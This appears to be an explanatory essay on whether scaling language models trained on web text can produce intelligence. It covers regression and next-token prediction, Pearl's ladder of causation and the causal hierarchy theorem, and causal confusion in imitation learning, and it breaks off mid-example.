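# Can scaling regression-style models on web-scraped data produce intelligence? The arguments and the evidence

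## Language models as regression, and what scaling means

A large language model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text, and writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the step. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Since 2018 developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means increasing the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computation while changing the method little. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) describes two camps, one that sees the models' results as evidence for the "scaling hypothesis" and another that worries the models are opaque and reason poorly. A blunt version of the second view is that these models are regression, regression finds correlations, and no number of correlations amounts to knowing why things happen.

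### From a fitted line to the next word

Regression means adjusting the numbers in a formula so that its predictions match recorded data as closely as possible. Suppose a seedling is 2 cm tall after one week, 3 cm after two and 5 cm after three. The formula "height = a + b × weeks" has two adjustable numbers, a and b. No straight line passes through all three points, so fitting the formula requires a measure of total error, usually the sum of the squared errors. That sum is smallest when a is 0.33 and b is 1.5, which gives a predicted height of 6.3 cm in week four. The same line predicts 78 cm in week 52, but the fit didn't test that prediction because it used no measurements from anywhere near that week.

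Next-token prediction swaps the height for a word. (A token is a word or a fragment of one. OpenAI's GPT-4o has a stock of about 200,000, according to Bilinski, Goldwasser and Ali (2026), in *GPTs for Those Who Know and Love OLS*, a tutorial for statisticians.) From the preceding text the model computes a score for every candidate. Suppose the text is "She put the kettle on the", the only candidates are "stove", "table" and "roof", and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. To get probabilities, raise the constant e (about 2.718) to each score and divide by the total. This is the softmax function:

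- stove: 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665
- table: 2.718 / 11.107 = 0.245
- roof: 1 / 11.107 = 0.090

The penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The loss is 0.408 if that word was "stove" and 2.408 if it was "roof". Calculus shows that when "stove" is the right answer, the loss falls fastest if the score of "stove" goes up in proportion to 0.335 (the probability it lacked) and the scores of "table" and "roof" go down in proportion to 0.245 and 0.090. The training program works this correction back through all the adjustable numbers in the model, then repeats the process at other positions in other texts, covering trillions of positions for a current model.

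Suppose that across the whole collection "stove" follows those words 50% of the time, "table" 30% and "roof" 20%. The scores above then give an average loss of 1.108. The lowest possible average is 1.030, and the model reaches it only when its probabilities equal the true frequencies. The remaining loss comes from variation in what people write, which no predictor can remove.

Both fits are cases of empirical risk minimisation: choosing, from a family of models, the one with the lowest average error on a given dataset. In symbols, the fitter picks the f that minimises

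(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the xᵢ are inputs, the yᵢ are recorded outcomes, n is the number of records and L is the loss. For the seedling, f ranges over straight lines, L is squared error and n is 3. For a language model, f ranges over every setting of a very large network, L is cross-entropy and n runs to trillions. The kinship is closer than the two losses suggest. As Bilinski and colleagues point out, squared error is itself a negative log-probability if the errors follow a bell curve, so both procedures look for the numbers that make the records most probable.

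### What the label settles

"Regression" is therefore a fair description of the training goal. It says very little about the formula.

Bilinski and colleagues consider modeling language with least squares, using one regression for each word in the vocabulary. Some of the "probabilities" would be negative, and with more inputs than observations, no single set of weights would fit best. A weighted sum of inputs also can't capture how the effect of one word depends on the others. Putting a softmax on top of the linear formula prevents negative probabilities, but the formula still can't capture this dependence. A neural network can, by stacking simple units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result on. In theory, two such layers can approximate nearly any function if they are wide enough. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020,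 has 96 blocks of layers and 175 billion adjustable numbers, compared with two adjustable numbers for the seedling's line.

So the fact that a model is a regression doesn't mean it can only draw trend lines. But the approximation theorem guarantees only that some setting of the model's numbers computes the desired function. Whether fitting the model to web text will find that setting is an empirical question.

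The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) gives a more careful version of the label in his notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*. Attention is the part of a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) that lets each word draw on the words before it. Shalizi observes that attention is a form of kernel smoothing, which E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each proposed in 1964. Kernel smoothing estimates an unknown value by averaging the known values, with more weight on the cases most like the new one. Attention does this with lists of numbers that stand for words, and training adjusts how likeness is measured. *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (Goulet Coulombe, 2025) draws the connection in the other direction, rewriting least squares in the form of attention.

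Shalizi says the field's vocabulary irritates him, but he adds that the equivalence "takes nothing away" from the engineering, since able people worked on kernel methods for years and got nothing like these results. He also thinks predicting the next word is a stronger goal than it sounds. A predictor that gets the probabilities of the next symbol exactly right, and can update its internal state from each new symbol, also gets the probabilities right arbitrarily far ahead. He leaves open whether today's models do anything like this.

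### How developers build a model in 2026

Fitting to a fixed body of text is now the first of several stages.

| Stage | What happens | Regression on scraped data? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Next-token prediction on trillions of tokens; the result is a base model | Mostly |
| Mid-training | More next-token prediction, on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection | In part |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The same loss, on example answers from people or other models | Regression, but on purpose-made data |
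| Preference training | Raters compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more probable | No |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The model attempts tasks, and an automatic check, such as running the code, decides the reward | No |
| Tool use | Developers train the model to search, run programs and act on the results | No |

Reinforcement learning differs most from regression on a fixed set of scraped text. Its data do not exist before training starts, because the model produces attempts, a check scores them, and the updated model produces the next attempts. Tools further reduce the model's dependence on the original text by supplying results while it is in use. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes how developers fine-tuned an existing model on machine-written records of multi-step tasks with tool calls, without doing any pretraining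 of their own.

Even the word "scraped" describes pretraining data only loosely. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Some came from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and OpenAI's own crawler, but the sources also include partners' archives, conversations with users, text from earlier models such as GPT-5.4, and samples of professional work that OpenAI commissioned. The summary doesn't separate pretraining from later training or give each source's share. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a similar mix for Claude Opus 5.5, followed by "substantial post-training", the usual name for all training after the base model.

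Pretraining, the regression stage, takes most of the computing time used to train a language model, though its share depends on what is counted. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives figures for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took about 1.05 million hours of processor time, while the later preference and reinforcement stages of its reasoning variant took 96,561. Counting failed runs and experiments raises reinforcement learning's share to 17% of all the computing behind Olmo 3. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that pretraining took roughly 235,000 of 250,000 hours. Olmo 3 and EngGPT2 are modest models, and the largest developers do not publish comparable figures.

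The later stages of training look far more important when judged by recent gains in ability. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining scaling. OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and after that the effort moved to reinforcement learning. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis go further in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, reporting that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one unchanged base model, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. SemiAnalysis is an outside firm describing a secretive company, so its account is limited evidence.

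Still, the stages are hard to separate, because the later ones build on what the model learned in the first. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, tested this directly by giving a smaller model three different amounts of extra next-token training on code and then applying reinforcement learning to each version. More next-token training led to better results from reinforcement learning.

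Criticism of "scaling on scraped data" strictly applies to base models. Defenders who cite the achievements of a 2026 product are citing the combined effect of that scaling and other training. Comparing base models of different sizes tests the claim cleanly, but few people use base models and few developers now report on them.

### Three meanings of intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, thinks the question of whether scaling leads to artificial general intelligence is probably ill-conceived, because he finds the concept of "general intelligence" meaningless. Even if the concept is meaningful, people in this dispute use "intelligence" for at least three different things, and evidence about one is often of little relevance to another.

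Most developers use "intelligence" to mean performance on tasks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 they were judging new flagship models mainly on long jobs that involve many actions, and much less on question-and-answer tests. On one series of tests of such long jobs, the top score rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. If this is what intelligence means, the systems plainly have a good deal of it, and the open question is how much of it comes from pretraining.

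A second meaning is correct prediction of the effects of actions in new situations. This is the meaning at issue when researchers ask whether a system has a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world works, and when critics make the complaint about correlation. A program might forecast hospital deaths very well from the drugs patients receive, but be quite wrong about what would happen if a doctor withheld one. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to build systems that learn world models from watching and acting. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of the dissenters, reports that the company has raised over $1 billion.

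The third meaning is the discovery of new explanations. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, told the magazine Transformer that a language model is "a very, very dense net" in which more data and parameters tighten the mesh but always leave some holes. In his view, a trained model recombines what it has stored and cannot produce a truly new idea without help from a symbolic system, one that manipulates explicit concepts. His company showcased a strong, light, flexible sheet patterned on a butterfly's wing. When two Transformer journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar, and scientists had already been publishing on such structures for decades. The episode does little to support Cao's case, and it also shows how hard this third meaning is to apply. A model that proves an old conjecture has certainly succeeded at a task.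 Whether the proof is also a new explanation depends on how much of it already existed in pieces, and people will disagree about that even after reading it.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

Critics of scale also differ in how much they claim. The strong claim is that no amount of text, parameters and computing will produce intelligence if the method stays the same. The weak claim is that scale alone is inefficient, and that even if it would eventually produce intelligence, some other method would need far fewer resources.

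*Causal Parrots* (2023), by the same researchers as *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022), argues that large language models "cannot be causal" and that their apparent successes come from causal facts already stated in the training text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Breaking news* that such models generalise badly outside the region around their training examples. This is the same problem as extrapolating the seedling's growth to week 52, but in many dimensions. Marcus writes, "There will never be enough data; there will always be outliers."

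The weak claim usually starts from a comparison with people. The Transformer article describes its writer passing a Florida driving test after 50 supervised hours. Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and still make odd mistakes. Waymo's system is not a language model, so the comparison suggests that this whole family of methods needs far more data than people do. It doesn't show anything specific to text, or that more data would fail.

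An example from Shalizi shows the difference between the two claims precisely. A source emits 0s and 1s by tossing a coin, except that 1s must come in unbroken runs of even length. Predicting it perfectly requires remembering only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. A language model sees a fixed window of recent symbols, and if the window holds only 1s, the model cannot determine whether that number is odd or even. No amount of data fixes this, so the strong claim holds for perfect prediction. But a window of 20 symbols is all 1s only about once in a thousand times, and a window of 40 about once in a million, so a larger window makes the problem negligible in practice.

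Shalizi's objection to the larger model is of the weak kind. He expects the model to succeed by accumulating special rules for longer and longer contexts, but the one-fact rule would have used the same data much more efficiently. He says he does not know what this means for real language models. A deep network might learn the one-fact rule within its context window, and a network that can write to a file can store the one fact it needs there.

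Some people who run the largest training programmes hold a view between the two claims. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that existing techniques might scale to general intelligence "with some innovation", and he puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

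## Why data from watching alone leaves cause and effect undetermined

The strong claim, that scaling will fail however far developers take it, needs an argument that holds for models of every size. The most exact one comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pearl won the Turing Award in 2011, largely for Bayesian networks, which let a machine work out the most likely disease from a set of symptoms. By then he had long believed that probabilities alone can't express cause and effect. In The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, a podcast interview, he points out that an equation linking air pressure to a barometer's reading can be solved for either one, so it doesn't show which causes the other. A robot that had only the equation might adjust the barometer to try to change tomorrow's weather.

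### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives each level its own notation:

- **Seeing**, P(y | x): how probable is y among the cases where x happened to occur? What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease?
- **Doing**, P(y | do(x)): how probable is y if someone sets X to x from outside? Will taking an aspirin cure my headache?
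- **Imagining**, P(yₓ | x′, y′): given that x′ and y′ in fact happened, how probable is it that y would have happened under x? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but not those above. For instance, a shop's sales records show what customers bought when the price was high. They don't settle what would happen if the shop doubled its price tomorrow, because earlier price rises may have happened under different market conditions.

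*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines all three levels using a structural causal model. The model consists of background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; observed variables V; a function for each observed variable, which computes its value from other variables; and a probability distribution over U. Running the functions produces the data that an onlooker would see. The operation do(X=x) replaces the function that sets X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. To evaluate a counterfactual, one first infers which background values could have produced what happened, then runs the altered functions on those same values.

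Their main example is an invented drug. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to some disease. With the drug, everyone who has the resistance survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70% of resistant people survive and 30% of the rest. Nobody can observe resistance directly, but it gives most of those who have it high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure. The three levels then give very different pictures of the same drug:

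- Seeing: 74% of the people who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who didn't.
- Doing: if everyone had to take it, 25% would survive. If nobody could, 40% would.
- Imagining: of the people who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived if they had taken it.

Resistance is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together. It leads people to get the drug and it also keeps them alive, so the drug looks like a lifesaver in the records even though giving it to everyone would be a disaster. (The doctors in the example are doing well, as it happens. About 90% of the untreated survivors would have died on the drug.)

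### Three models, one dataset

A smaller example shows why more records don't help. In model A, X is a fair coin and Y copies it 90% of the time. As a structural causal model:

X ← U₁  
Y ← X if U₂ = 1, otherwise 1 − X  
P(U₁ = 1) = 0.5, P(U₂ = 1) = 0.9

Model B swaps the roles, so Y is the coin and X copies it 90% of the time. In both models, X and Y are both 1 in 45% of cases and both 0 in another 45%. They differ in the remaining 10%, split evenly between X = 1, Y = 0 and X = 0, Y = 1. Because the two models produce data with the same distribution, no sample is large enough to tell them apart.

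If we set X to 1 by hand, the two models give different results. In model A, Y still depends on X, so Y is 1 with probability 0.9. In model B, the intervention means X no longer depends on Y, and Y is still 1 with probability 0.5.

Model C has a confounder, a hidden coin Z that comes up 0 or 1. X and Y each copy Z correctly 94.7% of the time, independently of each other. They match if both copy correctly or both fail, which happens with probability 0.947² + 0.053², or about 0.9. Model C produces the same data as the earlier models, but setting either variable has no effect on the other.

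| Model | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) | P(X=1 given do(Y=1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B: Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C: Z causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Timestamps would help a little. If X always comes before Y, that rules out model B but not model C, because the hidden coin may land before both.

If X may influence Y and hidden common causes may also affect both, we can conclude only that the probability of Y=1 under do(X=1) is between 0.45 and 0.95. Setting X to 1 changes nothing in the cases where X was already 1, so Y stays 1 in 45% of all cases and 0 in another 5%. In the remaining half, X was 0, and the data don't show what Y would have been if X had been 1. A billion more records would not narrow the range, because they would still lack that information.

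### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the coin example is typical. Write Lᵢ(M) for all the facts at level i of the ladder in model M, with seeing as level 1, doing as level 2 and imagining as level 3. Let M* be the true model. In the notation of *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), level j collapses to a lower level i if, for every model M with the same observed variables,

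Lᵢ(M) = Lᵢ(M*) implies Lⱼ(M) = Lⱼ(M*).

One level of the causal hierarchy collapses to a lower one when any model that matches the truth at the lower level also matches it at the higher one. If doing collapsed to seeing, a perfect record of correlations would be enough to answer every question about interventions. The set of models in which any level collapses to a lower one has measure zero, a result known as the causal hierarchy theorem.

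In informal versions of the theorem, "almost always" means that the exceptions have measure zero. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero chance of being exactly 0.5, although 0.5 is a possible result. Similarly, a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being one that collapses.

For every structural causal model, there is another that produces the same observational data but gives different answers about interventions. As in model C, the proof uses a hidden common cause to reproduce the whole pattern wherever the observed variables depend on one another. Where they are independent, it adds a causal influence that leaves no trace in the data.

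The exceptions are cases where experiments settle every counterfactual, as they do when Y always copies a coin X, but usually experiments can't do this. Suppose that in a perfect trial half the patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the half who would otherwise have survived. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, but a patient who took the drug and died would have died without it in the first case and survived without it in the second.

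This limit applies to models of any size. Bareinboim and colleagues add in a footnote that no amount of computing time, memory or data gets a reasoner from one level to the next. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, 2021) explains that a neural network can be flexible enough to represent any causal model and still be unable to learn the effects of interventions from observational data alone. In one family of systems analyzed in *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables, even with infinite observational data. That family is a worst case, so the result doesn't establish how much information is missing in an ordinary hospital or market.

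### How experiments and assumptions get round it

The theorem applies to a learner that has only observational data, but experiments can distinguish the models. If we set X to 1 a hundred times, Y should equal 1 about 90 times in model A and about 50 times in models B and C. Setting Y then distinguishes B from C. A randomised trial intervenes in the same way, because the experimenter's coin toss replaces whatever used to decide who got the treatment. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) measures how far one must go beyond observation to distinguish models that share the same observed history.

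The alternative is to assume something about the causes. In the drug example, suppose an analyst knows that doctors decide by blood pressure and otherwise prescribe at random. Pearl's adjustment formula then gives the effect of the drug from the hospital's passive records:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z is blood pressure. The analyst finds the survival rate on the drug separately for people with and without high blood pressure, then weights each rate by that group's share of the whole population. The 23.75% of people with high blood pressure all survive on the drug, as do 1.64% of the others. The weighted average is 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25, which is the correct answer, obtained without a trial.

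But the analyst's knowledge of how doctors prescribe came from outside the records. Pearl notes that, in the textbook case of one recorded common cause, the data can neither support nor refute the assumptions behind the formula. If the doctors also based their decisions on something that wasn't recorded, the same calculation would produce a wrong number, and nothing in the records would reveal the error.

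Other assumptions restrict the functions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites a result that observational data are enough to recover the whole model if every effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, and there are no hidden common causes. The paper also proves a version of the hierarchy theorem, which implies that no statistical test could verify assumptions strong enough to license causal conclusions in general. So any learner, human or machine, that gets from correlations to causes relies on assumptions it can't fully verify from those correlations.

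### What Pearl has said about AI

In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl described the achievements of deep learning as "just curve fitting". He added that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems, but people who repeat the phrase tend to leave this out. But he also wanted a robot scientist that could plan an experiment, and he thought a machine would need a model of its environment to become one.

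In his paper of the same year, he argues that changing the training goal doesn't help, since a system that optimises any property of the observed data, with no reference to the world outside them, remains at the level of seeing. Passive observation can't answer questions about interventions, "regardless of how big the data". Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote in The Wall Street Journal that no amount of data would let a learning program work out whether the rooster's crowing makes the sun rise.

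After ChatGPT appeared, Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked his co-author Pearl whether it had surprised him. Pearl replied that he had "to reconsider my proof", because he hadn't allowed for the possibility that the training text would itself contain causal information. He had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from their book, in which two riflemen shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal and the question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly explained that the other rifleman's shot would have killed him. When asked whether programs were still stuck at the bottom of the ladder, Pearl said that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text".

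He maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and said that if you gave it a problem with the same structure but about inoculations, you would have to prompt it from scratch. That prediction about how well the program generalises rested on his own trials of it in 2023 and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Pearl's later remarks are firmer about the limits. According to a summary of another conversation, *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he called the output of language models a "salad of rumors". In January 2026, in Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, he told the podcaster Sam Harris that language models summarise world models written by people and do not discover such models from data. He said that doctors have already interpreted a hospital's results by the time they reach a language model. Harris asked why a developer couldn't put in the hospital's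 data as well. Pearl answered that causation doesn't come out of correlation, and that there are "mathematical limitations that are not crossable by scaling up".

In the Peterman interview he adds that language models "do not violate the restriction of the ladder", because their input already includes information from its higher levels. This wording is more accurate than what he told Mackenzie, which it seems to contradict. The same theorem underlies both statements and still holds, but he changed his view of whether it describes a system trained on text.

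### Text about experiments

If model A described one world and model B another, people observing X and Y would record identical pairs of numbers in both. But some people would also experiment and write up what they find. In world A they would write, "I set X to 1 a hundred times, and Y came up 1 about ninety times." In world B they would write "about fifty times". Because the text differs, next-token predictors trained on each world's text would assign different probabilities to those sentences, and each could correctly answer what happens in its world when someone sets X to 1.

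The theorem needs two worlds that produce the same data, and here they don't. The web contains a vast number of sentences about the results of actions, in trial reports, repair manuals, recipes, and complaints that a fix made things worse. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a model trained on web text can answer questions about interventions. Repeating a reported result is much easier than working out the effect of an action that nobody has tried, and experiments on the models are needed to find out whether text predictors learn to do the harder task.

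The old limit still applies to some questions. If nobody in either world has set X, writers can only report the correlation and guess at the reason, and the two worlds may produce the same text. More of that text won't help. General knowledge might help, since a model that has learned how similar mechanisms work could supply the kind of assumption the analyst made about blood pressure. But the model could also pick up a wrong assumption that many people repeat, which is presumably what Pearl meant by rumours.

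Pearl's statement to Harris about scaling is therefore right for models trained only on passive hospital records, but unproven for models trained on web text. With hospital records alone, extra size doesn't help a model choose between causal explanations that fit equally well. No theorem sets such a limit for web text, and adding text can add reports of experiments that the smaller collection lacked. The limit on passive data applies to the causal reasoning program that Pearl proposes as well as to regression. Given only the pairs of numbers from the coin example, that program would report that the question can't be answered, whereas a fitted model would return a number. This is a real advantage of Pearl's program, but only in detecting when the data can't settle a question.

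Later stages of training complicate this further. Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning at the level of seeing and reinforcement learning at the level of doing, because a system that acts and observes the results is running experiments. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches only "level one and three-fourths". He said that a program that has played many games of chess can compare two moves it has tried, but can't infer anything about a third, or about doing two things together, without a causal model. This is too strong as stated, because chess programs built on neural networks routinely evaluate moves they have never played by generalising from similar positions, though nothing guarantees that the generalisation is right. When a language model learns by running code, it experiments only on code, which teaches it nothing directly about drugs or prices.

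### Did GPT-4 refute him?

Wu and Yu (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, argue that GPT-4 "thoroughly disproved" Pearl's critique of AI. Pearl held that a system working from correlations could not get past the bottom level of the ladder. ChatGPT, they say, learned only correlations between pieces of text, both in pretraining and in later tuning, and had no causal inference engine, yet it answered questions from the two higher levels. They cite test results for GPT-4 of 97% on deciding which of two variables causes the other, 92% on counterfactuals and 86% on identifying necessary and sufficient causes, all better than earlier methods.

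They think Pearl was arguing against statisticians who believe that all knowledge comes from data, and so he overlooked a second way to reach causal conclusions, which is to use what people have already written about the variables.

This is a persuasive account of what went wrong with Pearl's forecast. In 2018 very few people expected a program with no explicit causal machinery to discuss firing squads sensibly, and Pearl's framework gave a reason to think it couldn't happen. But Wu and Yu also write, mistakenly, that ChatGPT solved the higher levels with knowledge from the lowest level alone. Training finds statistical patterns among words, but many of those words describe interventions and counterfactuals. Similarly, a student who memorises the results of a drug trial uses only memory, but the results still come from an experiment. GPT-4's performance therefore doesn't refute the theorem,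 though it does contradict Pearl's forecast.

Wu and Yu think the mathematics of causal models is as useful as before, and that language models may fix its biggest weakness, which is that someone has to draw the causal graph before any calculation can start. A language model could propose the graph from what people have written, and the calculation could then use the adjustment formula. Pearl suggests a similar route to general intelligence. He told The Peterman Post that he sees no impediment to reaching it by combining the statistical ability of language models with a calculus of interventions and counterfactuals.

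They also hold that displaying causal ability is different from having it. They draw on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Their view of current models is close to that of *Causal Parrots*. But they allow that causal inference may turn out to be a very abstract kind of pattern recognition, in which case the distinction would matter much less.

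Surprisingly, Pearl rejects the Chinese room argument. He has argued that a system able to fake intelligence has it, because the number of possible causal questions grows so quickly with the number of variables that no memory could store all the answers. Language models get around this, he says, by taking answers from the internet, so he proposes a test without it. The system would receive raw records of patients, smoking and cancer and could run some experiments, but it could not read what people have written. Pearl doubts that a language model could work as a scientist under these conditions. The test must allow experiments because the theorem implies that a human scientist would also fail without them. The ban on reading is more debatable, because human scientists rely on what others have written. A fairer test might let the system read everything up to some date and then ask it about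 interventions that nobody had yet tried.

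## Whether training on a fixed dataset leaves models confused about causes

The causal hierarchy theorem is about which questions passive data alone can answer. It doesn't predict what a network will learn from a large, mixed dataset, or what happens when people use the network to act. In 2022 the machine learning researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued that scaling could fail here because of causal confusion, which means treating a correlate of an outcome as its cause.

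### The argument and how far its authors trusted it

The argument has five steps:

1. Developers scale models by minimising average error on a fixed dataset.
2. Some causes of what the data record are missing from the data. No model can then reach zero error, and anything that correlates with a missing cause helps it predict.
3. Training therefore produces models that use those correlations and confuse them with causes.
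4. People then use the models to act, and the actions create situations that the training data didn't contain.
5. In those situations the correlations weaken or reverse, and the models fail.

Step 1 describes base models. Kirk and Krueger knew that developers later fine-tune these models, and thought the most important and least certain question was whether fine-tuning could correct what pretraining got wrong.

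They ranked three predictions without giving percentages. They thought causal confusion was likely to stop scaled-up models from reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to stop them from understanding those concepts, and less likely still to stop them from becoming highly competent, at or above human level. They thought even the last possibility was worth considering. Performance, the prediction they were least confident about, is the easiest of the three to measure, and a very capable model would not refute their main prediction.

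People who expect scaling to work can accept much of this. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* agrees that a model that acts needs to predict the effects of its actions, and that static web data are poorly suited to that. It concludes that developers are probably "scaling the wrong thing", which is a reason to change the data rather than to stop scaling.

### Shorts, ice cream and the missing sun

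Kirk and Krueger's example is about summer clothes. People wear shorts when it is sunny, and they also buy ice cream. Suppose the data record clothes and purchases but not the weather. Someone in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time in sun and 25% of the time without it. A model that sees only the shorts has to give a single number, which is a blend of the two:

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 × w + 0.25 × (1 − w)

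Let w be the share of shorts-wearing that happens in sun. The best prediction is 77% (0.72 + 0.05) where w is 80%, and 38% (0.18 + 0.20) where w is 20%. A model fitted in the sunny place will be badly wrong in the cloudy one, even though people in both places respond to the sun in the same way. Researchers call this concept shift, because the probability of the outcome given the input has changed.

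Collecting data from both places does not solve the problem unless the records are labelled by place. With equal numbers of shorts-wearers from each, the best single prediction is 57.5%, which is 19.5 points too low in the sunny place and 19.5 points too high in the cloudy one. More records in the same proportions would not change that. Including some data from the place where the model will be used is not enough either. If the cloudy place supplies a tenth of the records, the model predicts 73% there, although the correct figure is 38%. With labels, the model could learn 77% for the sunny place and 38% for the cloudy one, but Kirk and Krueger thought such labels would be hard to get.

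Their formula has a small error. The weight w should be P(sun | shorts), the chance that it is sunny given that someone is wearing shorts, but they used P(sun), the overall chance of sun. In a town that is sunny half the time, where people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of other days, w is 80% and the right prediction is 77%, but their version gives 57.5%. Their argument still holds, because the correct w also varies from place to place. But they were wrong that a prediction carries over whenever the new place is as sunny as the old one, because people's dressing habits have to match too.

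The incorrect formula is Pearl's adjustment formula, which instead calculates the result of an intervention. If the sun is the only common cause of wearing shorts and buying ice cream, 57.5% of people in that town would buy ice cream if someone made everyone wear shorts. If shorts have no effect on buying, 57.5% is also the share who buy already. In that case, an ice cream seller who mistook 77% for the effect of shorts might give shorts away without selling any more ice cream.

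This example shows two failures that Kirk and Krueger don't clearly separate. A model can be wrong about a new place or about the effect of an action. Giving the model a label for the town fixes the first problem, but the model would still predict 77% and the seller would still waste the shorts.

Their argument adapts a remark in an earlier paper by Krueger and others, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). The method in that paper penalises a model when its errors are larger in some training environments than in others. A relationship that changes between environments produces uneven errors, so the penalty discourages the model from relying on it. In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit predicted its label better than its shape did during training, but the colours switched meaning in testing. The penalty led the model to use shape. The method still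 requires a record of which environment each example came from.

### Braking because the brake light is on

The worry about acting comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks learning to drive from video of a human driver. The first network's video shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network is trained on the same video with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

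A network can predict the driver's actions almost perfectly by copying the brake light. Suppose a clip has 200 frames and the driver brakes for 20 of them in a row. The rule "brake exactly when the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame afterwards, so it is right 99% of the time. But when the network drives alone, nobody else presses the brake, so the light never comes on and the car never stops.

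De Haan and colleagues tested this in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the network with the added input predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. Across the tasks, networks with this input either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's recent path predicted the human driver's actions better than a network without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions compared with the other's 3.4, with wide variation in both figures.

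The network with the lower prediction error behaved worse, which is a problem for anyone who judges models by that measure. But the pedestrian is visible in the braking frames. The rule "brake for pedestrians" gets all 200 frames right, so a long enough search for lower error should eventually favour the true cause over the light. That can't happen with the ice cream records, because they don't include the sun.

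When the confusing input is known, removing it works well. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) compares ordinary imitators with ones designed to ignore a corrupted compass. With mild corruption on a medium-sized navigation task, the ordinary methods did almost as well as the causal ones, and one did better than its causal version (80.5% against 76.6%). On a larger task with the same corruption, a causal method succeeded 51.8% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the best ordinary method, because small errors add up over a longer route.

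### When a model treats its own words as evidence

Imitation can also go wrong when the expert knew something that the data leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but without the expert's knowledge of where the prize was, correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

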